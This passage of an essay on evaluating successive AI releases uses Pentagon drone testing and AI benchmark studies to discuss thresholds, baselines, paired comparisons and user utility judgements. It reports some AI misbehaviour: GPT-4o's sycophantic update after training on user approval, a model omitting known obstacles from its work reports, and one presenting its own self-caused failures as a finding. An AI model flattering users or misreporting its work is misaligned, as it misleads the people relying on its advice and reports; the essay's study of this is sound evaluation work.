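The DOT&E training material gives real examples of misleading combined results. In shallow-water tests of a remotely operated minehunting vehicle, the combined result came close to the threshold even though most of the separate results fell below it. In tests of a Virginia-class submarine's mine-detecting sonar, the average appeared to have dropped since an earlier test because the later minefield contained a different mix of mines. The sonar had not become significantly worse. Changing the mix of tasks between two releases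 of an AI model can mislead testers in the same way.

Averages are particularly risky for AI models because their abilities are very uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% across models even as overall accuracy rose. Models with similar overall scores could also have quite different strengths. A buyer who needs a model to count vehicles in photographs would learn almost nothing useful from its overall score.

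The obvious remedy, a separate threshold for each important condition, soon requires too many trials. Requiring 29 failure-free trials in each of five conditions takes 145 trials, and a system that truly succeeds 95% of the time in every condition would pass all five less than once in a thousand attempts. For the minehunting vehicle, DOT&E's planners had a 93% chance of detecting a ten-point difference from the threshold when they pooled 112 targets, but a 76% chance for the 48 mines on the seabed alone.

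DOT&E prefers to vary the conditions deliberately and analyse all the results in one statistical model, so that trials in one condition also help to estimate performance in others. In one of its examples, this made the confidence intervals 25% to 50% narrower than separate analyses did. Recording a measurement instead of a pass or fail also helps, because a pass-or-fail score is the same for a missile that misses by one metre and one that misses by fifty. DOT&E estimates that recording the distance can cut the size of the test by half or more.

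Statisticians who advise the Pentagon have long objected to reducing a test to a single verdict. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) complained that focusing only on significance tests discards information that decision makers could use, and that reports often gave no estimate of how uncertain the results were. DOT&E advised testers in 2013 not to design operational tests around a single hypothesis. In its view, checking the requirement was only a small part of finding out where a system works and where it doesn't. I agree, but someone still has to approve or reject the system, and a report of its strengths and weaknesses leaves a manager who wants approval plenty of room to argue for it.

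### Requirements rewritten midway

Fixing the number beforehand is pointless if officials keep changing it. The National Research Council described shifting requirements in 70 large weapon programmes, where between about half and all of the performance characteristics changed. The figures come from a 2001 review by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

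The figures don't show how many changes lowered a requirement, and some changes were surely sensible, since an enemy may field a new missile or a cheaper design may prove adequate. But the Center's interviews suggest that problems in how the Army set requirements also led to changes. Senior officials believed that too many Army offices could generate requirements, and that requirements were approved without enough thought about cost or near-term feasibility. A threshold set without checking that it is feasible will probably have to be changed later.

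With AI, thresholds may go out of date in the other direction. Those programmes typically went two and a half years between revisions, and an AI developer may put out ten releases in that time. A 90% requirement that looked ambitious for the first release could be trivial by the tenth, and the depot would have good reason to raise it. It could do so honestly by announcing the new number before testing the next release and reporting the result against both the old and new numbers.

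### The measure can decide the verdict

The choice of measure can determine a test's outcome, even with a sensible threshold, a representative sample and no changes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture are not steaming. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and had the models answer repeatedly.

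The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers gave credit for a family only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the most generous measure, which requires correct answers in only some attempts.

With a threshold of 95%, all five models pass when scored on a single try but fail when scored on consistency. The choice of measure matters far more for weaker models. Across the 18 models, the gap between the generous measure and the consistent one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

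Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly in trial runs, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions. The effect of the measure is mostly arithmetic, though, since a model that gets a task right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get it right ten times in a row only 74% of the time.

The right measure for the requirement depends on the job. An engineer who asks for several designs and keeps the best one can use a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four. A mechanic who reads every suggestion needs a high success rate on single attempts. If the depot lets its tool order parts without asking, nobody will notice the occasional bad answer, so the requirement should call for consistency over a month of orders.

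## Testing a release against a baseline and judging its usefulness

Releases 3 and 4 both fall short of the depot's 90% requirement, so the depot has to compare them directly to decide which one the mechanics should use tomorrow.

The National Research Council considered such comparisons especially useful when a requirement lacks a solid basis, when the result depends heavily on the choice of scenario, or when a system seems to fall short of a requirement. Comparing the Marine Corps helicopter with its predecessor would be informative even if the 89% reliability figure was arbitrary. If a new radio narrowly misses its target range, officials still need to know whether it is better than the one troops carry now. Comparisons also help when a requirement is too narrow. The P-8A patrol aircraft exceeded its key requirements, but the Navy could learn whether it hunted submarines better than the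 old aircraft only by sending both after the same submarines.

In staged development, the baseline is the previous release, which comes with its own test results and a record of use in the field. Testers have far more to compare with than when a completely new prototype replaces an old system. The depot, for example, has months of reports that mechanics refiled after release 3 misfiled them. Those corrections show where to look for problems, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because mechanics correct only the mistakes they notice.

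Testers can't use a baseline to judge a function that the old release lacked. Release 3 couldn't order parts, for example, so the depot can't judge release 4's ordering function by comparing the two releases. The committee wanted testers to examine major additions separately, for safety and for how well they work with other equipment.

### Making the comparison fair

Both releases should do the same tasks under the same conditions. If release 3 sorted January's reports and release 4 sorted July's, any difference in their results might come from the weather or a new clerk's clearer handwriting.

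This is easy when a computer runs the tasks. It is harder with people, because a mechanic who has diagnosed a fault with release 3 will remember it when the same report comes up with release 4. Testers can divide the reports into two similar sets and have each mechanic work through one set with each release. Half the mechanics, chosen at random, start with release 3 and the rest with release 4, so that practice and tiredness affect both releases about equally. Testers also need to vary which set goes with which release, in case one set is easier. If each mechanic can use only one release, testers can pair mechanics of similar experience and toss a coin to decide who in each pair uses which release. The mechanics should practice with release 4 beforehand, because they are already used to release 3.

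The judges shouldn't know which release they are rating. For sorting, that means removing the release numbers and shuffling the answers before a senior mechanic marks them. The mechanics who use the tool will recognise release 4 because its screen shows one suggested fault instead of three, but the inspector who checks their finished repairs doesn't need to know which release they used. OpenAI also used blind judging in GDPval, a test built from the work of 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, experts compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other.

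Published comparisons between rival models often fall short of this standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) pointed out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, and the two models ran at different effort settings. Nine tasks can move an average by several points, so a buyer would do better to compare the models on the 113 tasks they share.

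### Thirty reports gained, eighteen lost

The depot's testers gave both releases the same 200 reports, so they can go through the answers one report at a time:

| | Release 4 correct | Release 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Release 3 correct** | 122 | 18 |
| **Release 3 wrong** | 30 | 30 |

Release 4 gains 30 reports and loses 18, which produces the net gain of 12. The reports that both releases got right, or both got wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, therefore uses only the other 48. If the releases were equally good, each of those 48 would be like a coin toss, and about 24 would fall each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

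(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 144 / 48 = 3.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that two equally good releases would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. (An exact calculation for 48 coin tosses gives 11%.) By the usual 5% convention, the testers have not shown that release 4 is better.

The same net gain could have been much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

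| Reports gained | Reports lost | McNemar's test | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.0005 | +2.7 to +9.3 points |
| 30 | 18 | 3.0 | 0.08 | −0.7 to +12.7 points |
| 60 | 48 | 1.3 | 0.25 | −4.2 to +16.2 points |

The average score rises from 70% to 76% in every row.

Using the same reports for both releases also makes the estimate more precise. If each release had sorted a different set of 200 and scored the same percentages, the interval would have run from −2.7 to +14.7 points. Some reports are harder than others, and with separate sets that variation adds uncertainty to the estimated difference between the releases.

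### How much worse would be acceptable?

A small enough test will almost never find a significant difference between two releases, even if one is better, so a p-value of 0.08 does not prove that they are equally good.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new release isn't worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin. Medical researchers use such tests when a new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects, and they want to know that patients won't lose much of the old drug's benefit. Software buyers are often in the same position. They may want a release because it is cheaper or fixes a security flaw, and they only need its accuracy not to be much worse than the baseline's.

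Suppose the depot sets a margin of two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for release 4 runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 12.7. Even the lower end is inside the margin, so release 4 is non-inferior. The testers can't quite claim that it is better than release 3, but they have good evidence that it is not much worse.

The depot has to choose the margin before the test, for the same reason that it has to fix a requirement beforehand. It can base the margin on the consequences of a loss. If the tool handles 1,000 reports a month, a two-point loss means 20 more misfiled reports a month, or 20 hours of extra work if each wastes an hour. The people who would do that work are better placed than the developer to judge whether the new release is worth it.

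A tight non-inferiority margin requires a large test. Release 4 met the margin with 200 reports only because it scored six points higher than the baseline. If the two releases were truly equal but disagreed on 24% of reports, a 200-report test would show non-inferiority about one time in twelve. The depot would need about 4,700 reports for an 80% chance of showing it.

The testers should then read the 18 lost reports individually. Perhaps release 4 confused two hydraulic faults in 15 of them, which go to the same workshop anyway, but filed a cracked landing-gear strut as ordinary wear in the other three. Those three errors could matter more than all 30 gains. Running both releases on the 18 again would also help, because a model may answer the same question differently on another try, and some of the losses may be chance. If the landing-gear errors persist, the depot could install release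 4 and send every report that mentions landing gear to a person.

### From correct answers to useful ones

So far the depot has compared how often each release is right. The best evidence of usefulness would be a change in outcomes that matter to the depot, such as quicker repairs. Testers could compare repair times on shifts that use release 4 with those on similar shifts that use release 3. But outcomes take time to appear and depend on many things besides the tool, such as whether spare parts arrived, so most testers also need utility judgements from people who know the job.

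Mechanics' ratings of a release are more useful when they describe a decision the mechanics might really make, such as whether to start a repair based on the tool's suggestion. "Do you like the new version?" is a poor question because it isn't tied to such a decision. Each judge should rate the work alone before the group discusses it, so that the most senior mechanic's opinion doesn't sway the others. A short written reason for each rating helps testers find out later why two judges disagreed.

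*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has most of these features. The researchers tested AI agents on projects that human freelancers had completed for pay. Three judges independently compared each piece of AI work with the client's brief and the freelancer's work, and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They rated it as not acceptable, acceptable and as good as the freelancer's, or acceptable and better. Each judge gave written reasons, and the majority decided the rating. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy the items on a list and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

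The judges knew which work was the human reference. That may have led them to decide a few close cases against the AI agents, but it can't explain the common failures, which included corrupt files and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Agreement between judges is the usual check on reliability, but high agreement shows very little when almost all the work fails. Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Almost every project failed, however, and two judges who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. In a separate exercise, judges chose between the work of two AI agents or called a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, that is about 0.36, which is better evidence than the 94.4% that the judges were seeing the same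 things. One judge preferred the first agent while another preferred the second only 5.9% of the time.

In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work, found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A buyer could save money by having an AI model do the judging, but this finding is a reason for caution.

### What the armed forces learned about asking users

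The Pentagon came to rely on utility judgements in 1994, when it created the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration programme. The programme bypassed most of the usual buying process and gave fairly mature technology to troops, who tried it in military operations or exercises. Their judgement of its usefulness, known as a military utility assessment, replaced a pass or fail against a long list of requirements.

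The idea was good, but the assessments were uneven. The Pentagon ran nearly 150 demonstrations between 1995 and 2006. Meyers (2007) reports in *A Risk- and Fuzzy Set-Based Methodology for Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration* that the Pentagon had no standard way to decide what each assessment should measure, and that auditors criticised many assessments as poorly designed or carried out. Asking experienced users for their opinions can seem so rigorous that nobody writes down beforehand what a useful system would do.

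Meyers proposed having experienced officers list and rank the risks of adding the prototype to a real operation. The testers would then derive a measure from each of the worst risks. He tried this on a simulated demonstration with a leader and three other military experts, and 20 specialists in such assessments reviewed the method favourably. Their approval is itself a utility judgement and doesn't establish that the method leads to better decisions. But the approach takes few resources and would suit the depot. For example, if the depot's mechanics worry most about a missed crack in the landing gear, the test should count missed cracks.

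In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a more complete method, called SCORE (System, Component and Operationally Relevant Evaluations), for military technology that was still changing between tests. Craig Schlenoff, Brian Weiss and their colleagues at NIST measured the technical performance of single components, particular capabilities and the whole system. They also asked users to judge how much the capabilities and the system helped them.

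The systems NIST tested this way included some that translated speech between English and Iraqi Arabic. Evaluators played the same recorded speech to each translator and scored the results. They also had US service members and Arabic speakers converse through the devices in staged military situations, then asked both sides what they thought.

Running both kinds of test on each new version lets developers see whether a technical improvement helps users. If a translation system recognises more words than the previous version but conversations are just as frustrating, the remaining problem may lie in the screen, the microphone or the delay before each reply. Users may also be happier with a version that is no more accurate, and testers then have to find out whether it helps them more or is only more pleasant to use.

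### When users preferred the wrong release

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Before launch, it did an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the existing version. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the users seemed to like the new version and that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good.

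Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI decided to launch it. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, encouraging their anger and supporting impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

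The comparison was probably accurate in the limited sense that people did like the answers. But approval of a single answer is a poor guide to whether the advice was good, particularly when someone asks about a quarrel or a plan to quit a job. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, and it believed that this had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the update was an improvement. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping at least one measure that the developer has not trained the model to improve.

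OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, though its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company has since promised to test for it and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when user comparisons look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing by its experts. That seems right, but the experts had mostly noticed a change in tone without identifying the fault, and a company that held back every release some tester found slightly off would release very little. A better response to a vague complaint is a quick test to identify the problem. For example, the testers could have given both versions 50 accounts of bad decisions and counted how often each version approved.

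More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless reported that most user feedback was negative, because the model solved very hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. He based this on online reactions, not a survey, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

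According to OpenAI's safety report on the same release, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A manager who relies on those reports would think the work was going better than it was, and might well rate the new release as more useful.

### Choosing what to compare with

The previous release is usually the first baseline to try, because the buyer's immediate choice is whether to replace it. But if a buyer uses no other baseline, small losses can add up over several releases. Suppose the depot installs release 4, which sorts 76% of reports correctly, and then accepts any release that scores no more than two points below the last. If each of the next five releases loses two points, the depot will accept them all. Release 9 will then sort 66% of reports correctly, ten points below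 release 4 and worse than release 3, which the depot had already replaced.

A proper non-inferiority test with a two-point margin would stop most releases that are two points worse than the previous one, since each has only about a 2.5% chance of passing with a 95% confidence interval. But with enough reports, a release that is one point worse will usually pass, and ten of those in a row add up to a ten-point loss.

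The remedy is to keep one early release as a second, fixed baseline and limit the total loss from it. The depot could require every new release to score no more than two points below release 4. For automated checks, it can store release 4's answers to a fixed set of reports instead of keeping the old model running. Tests with users are harder to preserve. A fixed baseline also becomes less demanding as technology improves, and after a few years any product on the market may beat it. The depot should then replace the baseline as openly as it would raise an outdated requirement.

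The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a central Pentagon archive of test results to track a model's performance across versions. This would make a slow decline much easier to see, as long as the tasks and scoring stayed the same.

A rival system is the right baseline for a buyer who could switch suppliers. A fair comparison includes the cost of switching and gives each product a set-up that suits it. In the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a computer's graphical interface. A buyer who tested GPT-5 only through the graphical interface would underestimate its completion rate by about half.

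The most neglected baseline is people working without the tool. If the depot's mechanics could file 85% of their own reports correctly, release 4 would be less accurate than no tool at all, even though it improves on release 3. The depot might still keep it to save time, but it would know how much accuracy it was giving up.

Ideally, testers would compare people alone, the tool alone, and people using the tool, since the combination can perform worse than either part. The Federation's memo describes a US military research programme on air combat in which test pilots could override an AI system flying the aircraft. The pilots often did so too early because its tactics were unfamiliar and they didn't trust them, a problem that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

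### How current models compare with professionals

The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents with a fixed baseline of work by human freelancers. Its 240 projects cover 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video production and game development, and the typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. In October 2025 the best of six AI agents, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

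Comparing each model only with its predecessor would have shown that models kept getting better, but not that they had gone from failing nearly every project to completing two in five.

Comparisons between agents were still useful in 2025, when clients would have rejected nearly everything that any agent produced. Mazeika and colleagues had judges choose between pairs of agents and converted the choices into chess-style ratings, with the freelancers fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, which means that judges would prefer Manus's work by odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. From these ratings, a developer could see which agent was getting closer to producing acceptable work.

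The result also depends heavily on which professional work is tested. According to Transformer, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human experts on GDPval in the same season that agents scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks were shorter, and the model received the relevant context at the start. The Remote Labor Index's longer freelance projects still leave out much ordinary work, such as projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected scores on both tests to rise with real usefulness, but warned that the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

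Epoch AI comes closer to an operational test by using tasks from its own office, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marking the models' work by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that a 65% score is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

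In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although a buyer comparing them on Epoch's index of benchmark scores would have found them roughly level.

Epoch's result also depended on the baseline. Two Claude models fell short of its employees at analysing a data centre but reached the level it would expect from a contractor. An office that normally hires contractors for such work could reasonably start using one of those models, while an office with its own specialists would have less reason to.

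Epoch has already made one such decision about its own work. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing a task that models can usually do makes the test harder, so anyone comparing averages from different rounds should first check that they cover the same tasks.

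## What Predator and Global Hawk show about the two methods

The depot's release 4 fails its requirement but does better than the tool it would replace. Two American surveillance drones, Predator and Global Hawk, had a similarly mixed record. Users judged prototypes of both aircraft useful before the Air Force had settled its formal requirements for them. Testers later found that each fell well short of its requirements, though commanders were already relying on it.

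### Prototypes before requirements

The Pentagon had good reason to try a new way of buying drones. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (1999) reports that the Pentagon had started and cancelled at least nine drone programmes since the Vietnam War, at a cost of $4 billion. One was the Army's Aquila, which the Pentagon committed to in 1979, when several of the main parts, including a jam-resistant data link, did not yet exist. In about four years the development cost grew from $123 million to $590 million. Operational testing showed clearly that Aquila did not meet its requirements, but only in 1987, eight years into the programme. The Army gave up after spending $1 billion.

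The Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration programme, which relied on troops' judgements of how useful a system was, reversed the order. A contractor built a few prototypes and a military command tried them, usually within two to four years. The Pentagon could then buy more, keep using the leftover prototypes, or drop the idea.

The prototypes had no formal operational requirement to pass, though some demonstrations had fixed limits. *Innovative Development* (Drezner and Leonard, 2002), a study for the research institute RAND, describes the demonstration of two high-altitude drones, Global Hawk and DarkStar. The only requirement was the price of each aircraft, and everything else, including altitude and endurance, was a goal.

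### What users learned over Bosnia

Predator was a good candidate for a demonstration because its designers had adapted an existing drone, the Gnat 750. The Pentagon wanted it to fly 500 nautical miles from its base, stay in the air for more than 20 hours and send back pictures almost at once. The Pentagon ordered ten aircraft in January 1994 and sent prototypes to Bosnia in 1995 and 1996.

The pictures persuaded military users that Predator was worth buying. The deployment also showed that the cameras could not see through cloud and that ice formed on the wings. The contractor responded with a radar that works through cloud and a system that seeps de-icing fluid over the wings. US Atlantic Command, which represented the users, concluded that Predator had enough military utility to justify building more, and Predator became a regular acquisition programme in August 1997.

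Measuring how often the aircraft could do its job took many more flights. In *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, an entry in its annual report for 1998, the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) analysed missions from March 1996 to December 1997. Weather had affected nearly half of them. DOT&E expected the de-icing system to save fewer than 10%, because crews would still avoid taking off into persistent ice.

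Breakdowns looked tolerable at first. Leaving aside the missions affected by weather, Predator completed 74% without a system failure forcing it to abort. But those missions lasted only 10.9 hours on average, and the Air Force wanted missions of 25 hours. By the end of the deployment, DOT&E estimated that Predator flew 36 hours on average between failures that affected a mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of getting through t hours without one is e^(−t/36):

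10.9 hours: e^(−10.9/36) ≈ 0.74

25 hours: e^(−25/36) ≈ 0.50

DOT&E therefore predicted that Predator would complete fewer than half of its 25-hour missions. The Air Force required an average of 40 hours between failures, but meeting that requirement would have raised the figure only to about 54%, so the requirement was too low for the missions that the same document described.

### The formal test of October 2000

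The Air Force approved its requirements for Predator in July 1997, after the demonstration. They required Predators to watch an area up to 400 nautical miles away for 75% of the time, which the prototypes had not done in Bosnia. One aircraft had to take over before another left, so the Air Force then had to develop a procedure for the handover.

Predator's operational test took place in Nevada in October 2000, with four aircraft, a ground station and 58 people. The main part was a week of continuous operations. Bad weather grounded the aircraft three times, and the testers lost the range for another day, so they flew little more than half the planned hours. A commander had also banned flights with the de-icing wings because of a safety problem. DOT&E still considered the test adequate to support its conclusions.

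It gave its verdict in a 2001 report to Congress and repeated it in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002): Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable as tested" during the initial operational test. The judgement rested primarily on the Air Force's own requirements:

| What the Air Force needed | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| An aircraft on station 75% of the time at 400 nautical miles | About 60%, by extrapolation, and only with a confusing handover procedure that a commander soon banned |
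| Accurate target locations | Errors about twice the permitted size |
| Good images from 30,000 feet away | Only in daylight; otherwise the aircraft had to be closer |
| Reliable radio communication through the aircraft | Unreliable and ineffective |
| Flights of at least 20 hours | Preventive maintenance due every 19.4 hours on average |
| Seven critical connections with other systems | Three certified |

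DOT&E found Predator ineffective because it located targets poorly, had weak radio links and struggled in even mildly bad weather, including rain. These problems hampered missions such as supporting air strikes, searching an area and rescuing downed crews. DOT&E found the aircraft unsuitable because it was unreliable, hard to maintain, awkward to operate and poorly connected to other systems. It acknowledged, however, that Predator could carry out surveillance and assess bomb damage when weather and enemy fire did not interfere.

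The Air Force's own testers looked at the same evidence and found Predator effective, though "not without limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite its reliability problems. They agreed with DOT&E about the aircraft's faults, but DOT&E gave more weight to the missions those faults would spoil. Even with a fixed requirement, somebody had to judge how many missed thresholds made the whole system a failure.

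### A star of the Afghan war

According to Whittle (2022), armed Predators were in Uzbekistan within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and were ready when the Afghan war began in October. Crews used them to follow vehicles and guide air strikes. They also sent live video directly to AC-130 gunships, so the gunship crews could study a target before reaching it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) quotes an Air Force general who, when asked about the test report, replied that Predator was "working well with us".

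The general was comparing Predator with the satellite and spy-plane images commanders were used to. Those were often days old, so live video for even part of the day was a large improvement. The formal test included no such baseline. It also left out the opinions of the pilots and planners who would use Predator's pictures to carry out strikes. They could have told the testers whether a location error twice the permitted size would ruin a strike or only require another look.

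DOT&E attributed the gap between the test and the war to crews in the field, who worked within Predator's known limits and had found ways around many of its faults, although some of the workarounds were cumbersome. This explanation is fair, and it also suggests how to use a bad test result. A commander who knows that Predator locates targets poorly can ask another source to confirm the position.

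Testers also did not examine Predator as an armed aircraft, its most famous use, because nobody had asked them to. The October 2000 test covered an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The Air Force began trying it with Hellfire missiles soon afterwards, called the work experimental and gave DOT&E no results. In trials, 12 of 16 missiles hit old tanks directly. Buyers could not have learned from the 1997 requirements whether a surveillance aircraft would make a useful weapon.

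The faults in the test report were nevertheless real. At least three Predators crashed in the Afghan theatre in the first months of the war, two of them because of ice on the wings, a problem users had noticed in Bosnia six years earlier. The Air Force did not say whether those two had the de-icing system. AccessWDUN (2002) reported in February that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed in six months. It also described a budget plan to spend $158 million on 22 more Predators and on upgrades. DOT&E complained that the programme had not made full use of assessments from 1995 to 2000, which had identified many of the faults that reappeared in the formal test.

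DOT&E later became more open to comparing new systems with existing ones. It described a test of the F-22 fighter in which F-22s would escort attack aircraft while F-15s, the existing fighters, flew similar missions. Testers could then report whether the F-22 did the job and whether it did better than the F-15. A similar comparison for Predator would have helped explain why an aircraft that failed its test was so popular.

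### Global Hawk: fielded first, tested later

Global Hawk is a much larger drone that flies at around 60,000 feet and photographs wide areas. Its demonstration was fairly thorough, with 63 flights and about 737 flying hours. Drezner and Leonard report that it could fly for 32 hours, short of the goal of 40, and cruised 5,000 feet lower than planned. Still, the radar images appeared to be high quality, and the flights showed that a large drone could operate by itself for long periods. In September 2000, US Joint Forces Command declared that Global Hawk had military utility.

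The flights also showed problems with support. Planning a mission was slow and laborious, and the contractors had known from the start that a system suited to sustained operations would cost much more. Managers decided not to pay for it because the definition of utility did not include the ability to launch missions promptly. Shortages of spare parts and trained people limited how many aircraft could fly at once. Overwork appears to have contributed to an accident that damaged one aircraft on the ground.

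Joint Forces Command, which judged Global Hawk, had also tried it with its own plan for assigning targets and distributing pictures. Air Combat Command, which would take over the aircraft, had a different plan, which the demonstration had not tested.

During a 2001 deployment to Australia, Global Hawk completed 13 of 14 planned flights in 46 days, but contractors' engineers and operators were in the control station for every flight. DOT&E warned that this support, together with experimental equipment and unusual methods, made it hard to predict how the Air Force would manage on its own.

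The Pentagon approved the first six production aircraft in March 2001, before the Australian flights. Late that year it ordered the programme to speed up and sent at least two Global Hawks to the Afghan theatre, where Air Force officers were delighted with them. In 2004 the Air Force planned to keep buying and fielding the aircraft without carrying out the operational tests in its approved plan. DOT&E objected in *RQ-4 Global Hawk Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, an entry in its annual report for that year. It argued that separating purchases from test results put users at greater risk of being unable to accomplish their missions. The contractor delivered three more aircraft that fiscal year, but no operational test took place.

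The Air Force tested a later version, Block 30, from October to December 2010. DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) reports that performance varied by task. With three aircraft making two or three flights a week, Global Hawk supplied about 40% of the surveillance that commanders requested. It was "not operationally effective" for near-continuous surveillance, and it was not suitable. Its images met or exceeded most operational requirements, but a separate sensor for intercepting signals did badly. Only 40 of 152 radar-detection scenarios and 6 of 75 communications scenarios produced the expected intelligence report.

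Poor reliability caused most of the trouble with surveillance. The Air Force required three aircraft to provide effective coverage for 55% of a 30-day period. They managed 39% in a seven-day trial from a main base with normal supplies. A simulation based on the test data gave 27% for a full 30 days with only a deployment kit of spare parts. Coverage was lower partly because of the limited supplies and partly because, over a longer period, parts keep failing and the stock runs out. Users who saw only a good week would have had little reason to suspect that coverage would drop.

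DOT&E also recommended better planning tools, because preparing a new mission took four weeks. Managers had set that problem aside during the demonstration more than a decade earlier.

This doesn't show that Joint Forces Command was wrong in 2000. It had judged an earlier and smaller version, and the images that impressed users then were still the best part of the system. But commanders could learn very little from a judgement that the images were useful about how many aircraft, mechanics and spare parts they would need to get them every day. The 2011 report was more helpful on that point than the single verdict on Predator. Commanders could see from it roughly what to expect if they needed a few flights a week, and that they would need another system for constant coverage.

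### DarkStar and Outrider

Predator and Global Hawk are well known because they reached the field, unlike two other drones that the Pentagon put through demonstrations in the same years.

DarkStar was a stealthy aircraft for watching heavily defended areas. The first prototype crashed on its second flight, in April 1996. The second did not fly until 26 months later and made only five flights, six hours in all, before the Pentagon cancelled the project in January 1999. By then the aircraft had proved unstable, and its expected price had reached $13.7 million, against a limit of $10 million. Early flight tests and the fixed price limit led to the cancellation before users had a chance to judge the aircraft.

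Outrider was a smaller drone for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. GAO compared the results of its demonstration with the objectives its managers had set beforehand. The aircraft was supposed to operate for three or four hours at a range of 200 kilometres, but it lasted only two. It needed two cargo planes to carry it instead of one, and aviation fuel instead of ordinary petrol. Nobody attempted the planned trials aboard ship.

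The Pentagon concluded that Outrider could not meet the needs of all three services. The Army still found it useful enough to let it compete for an Army contract, and the Pentagon ordered an open competition instead of buying it directly. Outrider's usefulness therefore depended on the user, and written objectives made it easier to see why.

Both cases support trying prototypes early, since the Pentagon stopped or redirected each project before committing to production. They are weaker evidence for relying on users' opinions alone, because the decisions depended heavily on fixed numbers.

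### Twenty-one projects out of twenty-four

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) looked beyond drones, examining 24 of the 99 demonstration projects the programme had started by then, and found that 21 had passed at least some technology to users. The armed forces bought more of the equipment in 13 of those cases and only kept using the leftover prototypes in the other eight.

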